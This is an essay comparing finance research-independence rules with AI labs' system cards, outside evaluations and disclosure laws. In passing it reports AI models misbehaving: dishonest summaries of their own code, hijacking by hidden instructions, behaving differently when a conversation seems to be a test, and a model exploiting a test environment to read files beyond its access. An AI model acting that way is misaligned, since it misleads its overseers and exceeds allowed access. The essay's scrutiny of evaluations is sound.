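# Research independence rules in finance as a template for AI lab safety disclosures

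## The conflict of interest in stock research and in AI safety reports

Sell-side research is the analysis of companies' shares that banks and brokers publish for investors. A typical report describes a company, forecasts its profits and gives its shares a rating such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". The same banks sell services to the companies they review, so a bank that publishes an honest but unflattering report may lose a customer. American regulators alleged that this conflict of interest had corrupted research at some of the country's biggest banks from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. American and European regulators now have detailed rules on who may supervise analysts, what may count towards their pay and what each report must disclose.

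The companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called labs, have a similar conflict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, publish reports on the risks of models they sell, and these reports are subject to far fewer rules than stock research. The safeguards used in finance could serve as a template, though some may fit AI badly.

### How banks earn money from the companies they rate

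A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), hires a bank to run the sale. The bank helps set the price, finds buyers and keeps a fee. If the company later sells more shares or merges with a competitor, it will probably hire a bank again. This work is called investment banking. The bank's analysts also write about the same company for investors, who traditionally have not paid for the research directly.

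Until May 1975, the New York Stock Exchange made brokers charge a minimum commission on trades, so they competed by giving customers research instead of lower prices, according to *Investment Research, Revisited*, a speech by a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Congress then allowed fund managers to keep paying for research through their trading commissions. A research department funded this way earns little revenue of its own and depends on the rest of the bank for its budget.

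In *Conflicts of Interest Faced by Brokerage Firms and Their Research Analysts* (2001), Laura Unger, then the SEC's acting chair, gave Congress the agency's view of four pressures on analysts. Their bank wants to win and keep business from the companies they cover. Favourable reports bring in more trades, and therefore more commission. The bank may link analysts' salaries and bonuses to banking profits. The analysts or the bank may also own shares in the companies.

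SEC staff had inspected nine firms that ran many IPOs, and seven reported that investment bankers influenced analysts' bonuses. At one firm, the head of investment banking set the bonus pool for the whole research department. In 308 of the 317 IPOs the staff examined, the bank that sold the shares also published research on them. Of 57 analysts, 16 had invested in a company before its IPO and later started covering it with a "buy" rating.

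Companies could put pressure on analysts too. *How Can Analysts Maintain Their Independence?* (Unger, 2001), a speech given that spring, cited a survey of 300 chief financial officers in which one in five admitted withholding business from brokers whose analysts had published unfavourable research. A company could also threaten to stop its managers from talking to a critical analyst, who would then have less to write about.

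Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy, Maureen McNichols and Brett Trueman studied 438,000 stock recommendations from 463 banks and brokers. The share of "buy" ratings rose substantially between 1996 and 2000, and at one point 74% of ratings were buys and 2% were sells, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004). By the end of June 2003, 42% were buys and 17% were sells.

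These numbers alone don't prove that the banks did anything wrong. Share prices had been rising for years, and optimism was common. The drift also appeared at brokers that regulators never punished. And analysts at Merrill Lynch, one of the largest banks, vetoed deals for companies they could not recommend, so one would expect the bank's clients to include many companies its analysts liked. The analysts' own e-mails are much stronger evidence against the banks.

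### What Merrill Lynch's analysts wrote in private

Henry Blodget led Merrill Lynch's research on internet companies from 1999 to 2001. Merrill gave each share two ratings, one for the coming year and one for the longer term, from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). Blodget never gave an internet share a 4 or a 5, according to the SEC's *Complaint* against him. A junior colleague told one banking client that "we don't cover anything below a 3."

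In September 2000 Merrill won a contract to raise money for the European arm of GoTo.com, a search advertising company, and agreed to start covering its shares. That November Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion. The analyst saw no reason to own the shares and thought they could fall much further. The analyst wrote that a more favorable rating would hurt Merrill's ordinary customers and that "the whole idea that we are independent from banking is a big lie".

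Research managers wanted to start GoTo at a rating of 3-2. A banker replied that the plan, as he understood it, was to publish a 3-1 (neutral for the year and "buy" for the long term) once the share price reached $10, and that nobody wanted to see a 3-2. The price passed $10 the following week. On 11 January 2001 Blodget published a report in which he rated GoTo 3-1 and predicted it would be "a survivor". When an investor asked him the same day what was so interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees, he replied "nothin."

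Merrill raised its rating on GoTo in April. By early May the share price had risen steeply and Blodget was telling a client that the shares were "overdone", yet Merrill recommended them in two more reports that month. On 25 May GoTo's executives told a Merrill banker that they were leaning towards another bank for their next share sale. A few hours later an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and he welcomed it with an obscenity about the company. Merrill published the downgrade on 6 June, the morning GoTo named its banks and left Merrill out.

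The SEC set out similar contrasts for six other companies. Four of them appear here.

| Company | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace | 20 October 2000: "piece of junk" | 1-1, the top rating, until 11 December 2000 |
| Internet Capital Group | 5 October 2000, with the shares at $12 to $15: "Going to 5" | 10 November 2000: 2-2, a rating that stood for a gain of 10–20% |
| LifeMinders | 4 December 2000: disbelief, in cruder words, at how bad the company was | 21 December 2000: 2-1 repeated |
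| Excite@Home | 29 January 2001: "it's falling apart" | 8 March 2001: 2-2 repeated, with a remark on the company's upbeat tone |

In late 2000, Merrill's research managers asked every stock analyst to list their contributions to investment banking that year. Blodget listed more than 52 completed or possible deals and estimated the revenue from deals his group had worked on at about $115 million.

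Merrill and Blodget settled without admitting or denying these allegations, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003), and no court tested them at trial. Blodget paid $4 million and accepted a permanent bar from working with any broker, dealer or investment adviser. The e-mails are still quoted evidence, and it is hard to think of a context in which "nothin" would be compatible with the same day's report.

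### The Global Settlement and the rules that followed

Merrill was one of many banks with this conflict. Jack Grubman, the star telecoms analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, reportedly called the network company Focal a "pig" on the day his team repeated its "buy" rating. According to the SEC's *Complaint* in the Grubman case, the bank earned more than $790 million in banking fees over three years from companies he covered. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, was the main architect of a joint deal with the banks known as the Global Settlement (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*, Reuters).

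Ten banks settled in April 2003 and agreed to pay $1,387.5 million, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). The total consisted of $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in repaid gains, $432.5 million to buy independent research for the banks' customers, and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney agreed to pay the most, $400 million.

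Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners also settled in August 2004, for $87.5 million and $12.5 million. Deutsche Bank's payment included $7.5 million for handing over its e-mail late, which delayed the investigation by more than a year, according to *Deutsche Bank Securities Inc. and Thomas Weisel Partners LLC Settle Enforcement Actions* (2004) from NASAA, the association of state and provincial securities regulators. The analysts Grubman and Blodget paid $15 million and $4 million, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. In total, twelve banks and two analysts paid $1,506.5 million, usually rounded to $1.5 billion.

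The banks also promised to keep research physically separate from investment banking, to stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and to keep analysts out of sales pitches. These special restrictions ended after the SEC agreed in December 2025 to drop them (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025).

The settlement bound only the firms that signed it. General rules reach much further: Robert Cook, in *Time to Move On*, counts more than 250 other firms under the American ones. Cook runs FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. Five sets of rules matter most for the comparison with AI:

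- Section 501 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) calls for rules that separate research from investment banking and make analysts disclose conflicts.
- Regulation Analyst Certification (US, 2003) makes analysts certify that a report gives their true views and disclose any pay linked to those views.
- Rule 2241 (US, 2015), in the outline in FINRA's *Research Analyst Rules*, makes brokers manage and disclose research conflicts and forbids promises of favourable research.
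- MiFID II (EU, applied from 2018) treats research that comes free with trading as a possible inducement to fund managers, and originally made them pay for it separately.
- The Market Abuse Regulation (EU, applied from 2016) makes anyone who publishes investment recommendations present them objectively and disclose their own interests.

### What a system card is

The closest equivalent in AI to a stock research report is the system card, which some labs call a model card. It covers a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and is usually published when the model is released. The lab writes it about its own product, largely from its own tests.

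Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, is a typical example. It opens with the model's gains in coding, office work and scientific reasoning, then covers tests run before release. The first of these are tests under the company's safety framework, a lab's written policy on which test results call for which safeguards. The summary reports "no new concerning alignment properties", where alignment means the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. Sales points and risk findings appear on the same page, much as a bank's research report might once have served both investors and bankers.

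Reviewers and potential buyers both read these cards, though some buyers rely on someone else's digest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major model releases, worked through the 319-page card for *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and admitted to skipping parts. Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the same card for engineering teams. It highlighted how often the model gave a dishonest summary of its code (4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for an older model) and how often hidden malicious instructions could hijack it. Those figures are relevant to a company deciding whether to buy a model to work on its software.

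A reassuring card therefore has commercial value. Anthropic cited the card's finding of a low level of misaligned behaviour in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, just before comments from early customers. A worrying result can also cost a lab money by triggering safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Each restriction removes something customers might have paid for, so a lab has a financial reason to prefer results that allow fewer restrictions.

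Having a motive to shade a finding does not prove that Anthropic or any other lab has done so. Labs also have reasons to be candid, since a model that misbehaves after a glowing report would embarrass its maker. But banks also had reputations to protect. Unger made that point about analysts in April 2001, when, by the SEC's account, Blodget and Grubman were publishing views they did not hold.

### Three pairs of documents

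Some reports on a company's shares come from banks that want its business, and some reports on an AI model come from the lab that built it, but others come from elsewhere. The two most important facts for judging a report's independence are who wrote it and who paid for it. Sorting reports by these facts gives three pairs, each matching a type of stock research with a type of AI report.

| Who writes | Who pays | In finance | In AI |
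|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of a firm with something to sell | That firm | In-house bank research | A lab's system card |
| An outside organisation | The company under review | Issuer-sponsored research | An outside evaluation that the lab pays for |
| An outside organisation | Anyone except the company under review | Independent research | Independent testing |

A bank's in-house research is comparable to an AI lab's system card because in both cases an employee writes about something whose good reputation makes the employer money. The comparison is imperfect because a bank's analyst judges another company, while a lab reports on itself.

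In issuer-sponsored research, a company pays for all or part of the research about itself. The AI counterpart is a lab paying an outside evaluator to test its model or review its safety claims. The researcher or evaluator has no shares or models of its own to sell, but presumably wants to be hired again. Finance treats this as a separate problem. *UK Investment Research Review* (Rachel Kent, 2023) recommended a separate code of conduct for issuer-sponsored research.

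In the remaining pair, the company under review pays nothing, though investors, governments or charities may still pay the authors. Some evidence suggests that this independence mattered in finance. Between 1996 and mid-2003, "buy" recommendations from firms with no investment banking business beat those from investment banks by about 8 percentage points a year, according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*. But the banks did better on "hold" and "sell" recommendations, by 4 points. That is roughly what one would expect if banks' analysts criticised a company only when the case against it was overwhelming, though it also suggests that they knew their companies well.

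Outside testers of AI may face a similar trade-off between independence and knowledge. A lab decides which outsiders can examine a model before release, and an evaluator without a contract may have to wait until the model is public.

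## What AI labs publish about safety and what the law requires

Most of what an outsider can learn about a new model comes from the lab that sells it. Anthropic and OpenAI published long system cards for their flagship models on the day they launched them in November 2026. Google DeepMind has split similar material between short cards and separate safety reports, and xAI's card for Grok 4 is dated weeks after the model launched. Legal duties to publish now apply in California and the EU, and New York's are due to start on 1 January 2027.

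### Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again two versions of one model, on 9 November 2026, according to its launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The system card came out the same day. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section. The card follows nearly the same order as the September card for version 5.1: tests under the safety framework, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of agents that act on a user's behalf, alignment, and the model's welfare. The September card has more than 200 pages, about 40 of them on coding, science and office skills. In that card, Anthropic wrote that it had run most of the evaluations itself.

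Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that version 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2.

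The evidence for that call includes an exercise in which 32 participants used the model for a difficult scientific task involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from an estimate of 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's contributions.

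Mowshowitz agreed that this falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have met the threshold. It's a fair question, because without a number the decision rests on the judgement of a company that may lose sales if the threshold is crossed. Merrill Lynch's analysts often didn't believe their own ratings, but a "2" at least stood for a predicted gain that anyone could later check against the share price.

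The lab also sets its own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good technical reasons for these changes, but a bank has no similar power to change Rule 2241.

Mowshowitz disputes one of the November decisions, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered its "Autonomy Threat Model 2", which concerns the automation of AI research. A few days before that conclusion, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Whether that speedup should count depends on how one interprets the threshold, and for now Anthropic decides that.

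METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, both tested Mythos 5.2 before release. In its summary, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR opened with a note on independence, which said that Anthropic paid nothing for the work and could review and edit METR's draft, and that METR signed off on the final text in the card.

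The note is welcome, but it leaves out how much an evaluator depends on the lab for its evidence. For the September model, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member) and on what it already knew about earlier models. It also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. Anthropic then cited METR's findings in the card as consistent with its own assessment. That agreement lends the assessment some support, but less than two separate investigations would, because Anthropic supplied much of the evidence for both.

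Anthropic has since offered outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its stated reason was that publishing some safety evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so an outsider should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

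The first results show how little of that evidence may reach the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

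#### What the card leaves to other documents

A card from Anthropic also contains only part of the safety case. The argument that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment is in its Risk Report, which is published with redactions, and each card updates that argument. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from the internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". So a buyer who wants to know how well anyone has checked a card's alignment claims must find at least two more documents.

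The cards themselves also have gaps. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's reviewers looked at the model's internal workings during simulated conversations and scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had treated it as a test and acted on that belief. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of conversations, against 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the card hardly estimates how much treating a conversation as a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount the good results.

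Still, whatever commercial pressure Anthropic's staff face, the company has published some bad news. An advertiser would not have volunteered the 43%, and the September card contains other unflattering findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that an outside tester had watched the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached.

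### OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a section on safety and alignment directly before the one on pricing.

The card follows OpenAI's safety framework more visibly than Anthropic's does. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists the evaluations it used to decide whether a model had reached "High" or the next level up, "Critical". Both models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

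A high rating for dangerous abilities can help sell a model, because some customers want one that is very good at cybersecurity. So it is not necessarily a sign of candour that OpenAI gave two products its top danger rating for hacking on the day it put them on sale. A "sell" rating on a stock was bad news for the subject company, whereas a "Critical" rating may both alarm a regulator and impress a buyer. A reader looking for signs of bias would do better to examine the tests of safeguards, where a poor result doesn't attract customers.

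SecureBio, which tests whether models could help with biological attacks, found such a result. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October and received preliminary findings four days later. An early variant of the model, running without the separate filters OpenAI adds, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards customers would get had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before launch.

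In this case, an outside evaluator found a fault and the lab fixed it before selling the product, which is about the best result to hope for from pre-release testing. SecureBio's own account did not become public until 2 December, 15 days after launch.

Other tests in the card came from OpenAI or organisations working with it. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the descriptions of three:

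- In Bio-Probe, the model predicted which hypotheses would survive an experiment, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- In EUREKA-Bench, it devised new methods in computational biology, and OpenAI scored accuracy and novelty separately.
- In an evaluation by Sequitur Research, it carried out part of a laboratory workflow in simulation, on harmless organisms.

OpenAI labelled the first two "exploratory". They are interesting science, though it's unclear what result on either would have changed a rating.

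Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, remarked that much of a system card has to be included in case something goes wrong, but looks as one would expect. The pages of small print at the back of stock research reports have the same problem.

OpenAI also revises cards after publication. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in its contents as outside evaluators of alignment. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the passage on the limits of its own alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and recorded the revision in a public change log. The revision made the card more honest, but it came too late for anyone who had already relied on the more confident version to choose the model.

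### Google DeepMind, xAI and the late cards of 2025

Google DeepMind gives the full results of its safety evaluations in separate reports and summarises them in its model cards, according to its frontier safety page. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February for a predecessor of Gemini 4, describes the cards as a source of "essential information" and warns that the company may update them. The company gives its reasoning in the separate reports. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, for example, it explained that it had studied how the model might help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and called its estimates of that harm "highly uncertain".

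Those reports apply a framework that Google has revised three times since May 2024. Under version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), the company identifies levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without added safeguards, then tests for signs that a model has reached one. Separating the card from the report is sensible, since few readers need both, but it allows a card to appear on time while the evidence behind it arrives later or not at all.

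Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at an AI summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' abilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still none. Fortune reported that when the card appeared, one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". A fuller report followed on 27 June, about three months after the model became available.

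According to the same Fortune article, AI safety experts also criticised Meta's card for Llama 4, which was about as long and detailed as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". All three labs decided for themselves what safety information to publish and when.

xAI, the lab founded by Elon Musk, was slower still to start. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks later. The card sorts risks into malicious use and loss of control, following the company's own risk framework. Its first sentence, though, is about the model's "state-of-the-art performance". Investors who bought shares on the strength of a bank's report at least had the report when they bought. Grok's first customers had only xAI's marketing and whatever they could find out for themselves.

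### What the laws make labs publish

These delays happened before any law set a deadline. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The EU AI Act also covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how labs can comply.

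| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much as in California | Summary of training data under the Act; summaries of the safety framework and model report under the code, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Regulator only | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Full framework and model report; serious incidents |
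| Outside evaluators | The lab describes how far they took part | Much as in California | The code calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions |
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Similar ban | Possible fines for misleading information given to the European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for new models; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

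SB 53 applies its basic duties to any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card counts if it contains the required information. A delay like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. The statute defines "frontier", so a lab could not avoid these duties simply by saying that its model did not qualify.

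The law already affects what labs write. Anthropic said in its September card that it keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and the EU code, and engages external evaluators under that framework.

#### Outside evaluators under the laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it does not require the developer to use any. A developer can lawfully report that it used none, though doing so would be embarrassing.

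Under the EU code, a lab that signs the safety chapter agrees to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

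But in the EU, most of the information goes to the regulator. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, including the results of outside evaluations. It publishes only a summary, and only where that would help assess or reduce risks. Europe's regulator may therefore end up better informed than California's, while customers in Europe may end up less informed. In finance, by contrast, banks disclose conflicts in the research report itself, because investors are the ones a conflicted analyst would mislead.

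#### False statements under SB 53

Among the provisions of these laws, California's ban on false statements comes closest to addressing the problem at Merrill Lynch. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not misstate its compliance with its own framework. Statements are exempt if they are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Henry Blodget's e-mails would have defeated a good-faith defence, and a lab's internal messages could presumably do the same.

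The ban is narrow, however. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Much of a system card deals with lesser matters, such as how honestly a model reports on its own work. A lab that slanted those results would face more legal risk from general laws against deception than from SB 53. SB 53 also lets labs make redactions in what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions.

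### How complete the reports are

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) measured the quality of the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed then available. It checked each chemical or biological benchmark in the reports against STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin helped write. STREAM has 28 criteria, such as giving the number of questions, showing an example and comparing the model's score with that of human experts. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark.

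For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent their judgements to the labs for comment before finalising them. The table shows how many criteria each report at least partly met. OpenAI's two figures are for individual tests, while the others are each report's best result on any test.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
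|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form biological risk questions |
| Claude Opus 4 | at most 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at most 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, so each lab could have improved a good deal by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven. Reed and colleagues found no example questions, no full account of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and no concrete statement of what result would have proved a conclusion wrong. Mowshowitz's November 2026 complaint about the CB-2 threshold is similar to the last point, so at least that weakness seems to have lasted.

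Omissions like these can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of practical virology, which suggests no increase in risk. It used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. This was hardly deception, since OpenAI disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, but readers of the card would still have got the wrong idea.

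Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model scored higher on three tests and plausibly matched the experts on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. The same results can accurately be described as "somewhat better than our last model" or "as good as an expert", and the first description is much more comfortable for the company selling the model.

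These findings are more than a year old and cover only one kind of test. Cards have since grown much longer. The December 2025 AI Safety Index is a broader assessment from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. It graded eight companies in six areas of safety. Its expert reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. Those grades are only a rough guide to the cards because they cover governance and planning as well as published reports.

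A more important limit here is that none of STREAM's 28 criteria covers who paid for a test or whether the lab could edit an outsider's findings. A lab could get full marks for a model card written entirely by people who stood to profit from a good result.

### What nobody has to disclose

Under the three laws, labs must now tell the public more about their tests, but very little about the independence of the people who run them. A few evaluators fill some of the gaps voluntarily. The main omissions are these:

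- **Payment.** No lab has to publish what it paid an outside evaluator, or whether the evaluator does other work for it. METR's statement that it was unpaid is METR's own policy.
- **Editing.** SB 53 makes labs explain redactions in their own documents, but not say whether they changed an evaluator's text before it went into a card.
- **Selection.** A lab can choose a friendly evaluator over a critical one without telling the public whom it turned down.
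- **Personal stakes.** The employees who write a card need not reveal whether they own shares in the lab or how a successful launch would affect their pay. The EU code asks signatories to set incentives that encourage unbiased risk assessment, but leaves the details to them.

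## Separating research from sales

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to work out how much it matters. Finance regulators also try to separate the people who write the report from the people with something to sell. Most of the US rules on this are in paragraph (b)(2) of Rule 2241.

FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires each broker to write and enforce its own policies for managing research conflicts, which must include certain specific bans and limits. An employee who violates one of these also personally breaches the rule. Firms that do little investment banking (on average, at most ten deals a year and $5 million in revenue from them) are exempt from several provisions.

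### From choosing a company to publishing the report

Suppose an analyst at a large bank may start covering a software company that is about to go public, and the bank's investment bankers want to run the IPO.

Under provision (B), bankers may have limited input into whether the bank covers a company, but research managers must make all the final decisions. Coverage can itself be a favour. For example, Merrill Lynch agreed to start covering GoTo when it won the company's banking business. If the bank later drops the company, another part of the rule requires it to tell customers and, where practicable, publish a final report with a rating, so it can't quietly stop covering a client in trouble.

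Provision (C) bars investment bankers from supervising the analyst or influencing the analyst's evaluation or pay. Provision (D) leaves the research budget, which covers the analyst's salary, data and any assistant, to senior managers who have no part in investment banking. The bank can still fund research from its overall profits.

Then comes the draft. Provision (A) bans bankers from reviewing or approving it, and the bank must restrict or prohibit review by anyone else who isn't directly responsible for the report. Legal and compliance staff are the exception. Under provision (N), the software company may see parts of the draft, but only to check facts. The procedure for this is quite strict:

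1. The analyst gives legal or compliance staff a complete draft.
2. The analyst sends the company selected sections, without the summary, rating or price target.
3. If the analyst then wants to change the rating or price target, legal or compliance staff must receive a written reason and authorise the change in writing.
4. The bank keeps the drafts and the final report for three years.

Provision (G), the broadest, requires "information barriers or other institutional safeguards" that protect analysts from review, pressure or oversight by bankers and anyone else who might be biased, such as sales and trading staff. The conduct of the banker who told Merrill's research managers which rating he expected for GoTo would be hard to defend under this provision.

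Bankers try to win the IPO and then sell the shares. Provision (L) keeps the analyst out of pitches, where the bank asks the company for business, and road shows, where the company and its bankers present the shares to investors. The bankers' pitch may name the analyst who would cover the company, but FINRA treats even a mention of the analyst's industry ranking as a hint of favourable research. Under provision (M), bankers can't direct the analyst to market the deal or talk to customers about it. The analyst also can't discuss the deal with a customer while bankers or the company's managers are in the room. According to the SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2015), FINRA believed that their presence could make an analyst less candid.

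If the bank wins the business, its analyst must wait before publishing. Provision (I) sets a quiet period of at least ten days after an IPO, and three days after a later share sale that the bank managed. The 2015 rule cut these from 40 and ten days respectively. Analysts can still write about significant news during a quiet period if legal or compliance staff approve. The quiet periods don't apply to "emerging growth companies" (broadly, newly listed companies below a revenue limit).

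### Chaperones under the Global Settlement

The banks in the Global Settlement had to follow stricter terms as well. The SEC's *Addendum A* contains the original version.

| | Global Settlement, as signed | Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Covering a particular company | Bankers have no input | Bankers may have limited input |
| Research budget | Senior managers ignore banking revenue; the audit committee checks every year | Senior managers outside banking decide |
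| Talks between analysts and bankers | Banned, with listed exceptions | The bank designs its own barriers |
| Offices | Physically separate | No specific requirement |
| Legal and compliance staff | Research has its own | No specific requirement |
| Changes of rating | A committee without bankers reviews them, in advance where practicable | Written authorisation for changes made after a fact check |

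The biggest difference concerned conversations between bankers and analysts. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion on a possible deal had to ask through research managers or with a member of the legal or compliance staff present. The second arrangement is known as chaperoning. Bankers and analysts could talk freely about anything unrelated to banking or research.

A separate exception covered the committee that decides whether a bank takes on a deal. Analysts could give the committee their views with the bankers present, but they also had to have a chance to speak without the bankers. This precaution is sensible and takes much less effort than supervising every conversation.

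In 2010 a court relaxed some of the settlement's terms. Bankers and analysts still needed a chaperone when they discussed the merits of a deal, according to Posner, a writer at the law firm Cooley. The banks continued to argue, in the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, that the settlement blocked harmless contacts that Rule 2241 would allow, such as a banker asking for the dial-in details of a public research call or listening silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers. On 16 December 2025 a federal judge granted the banks' request to end the remaining restrictions, according to NYU Law's record of the Merrill Lynch case.

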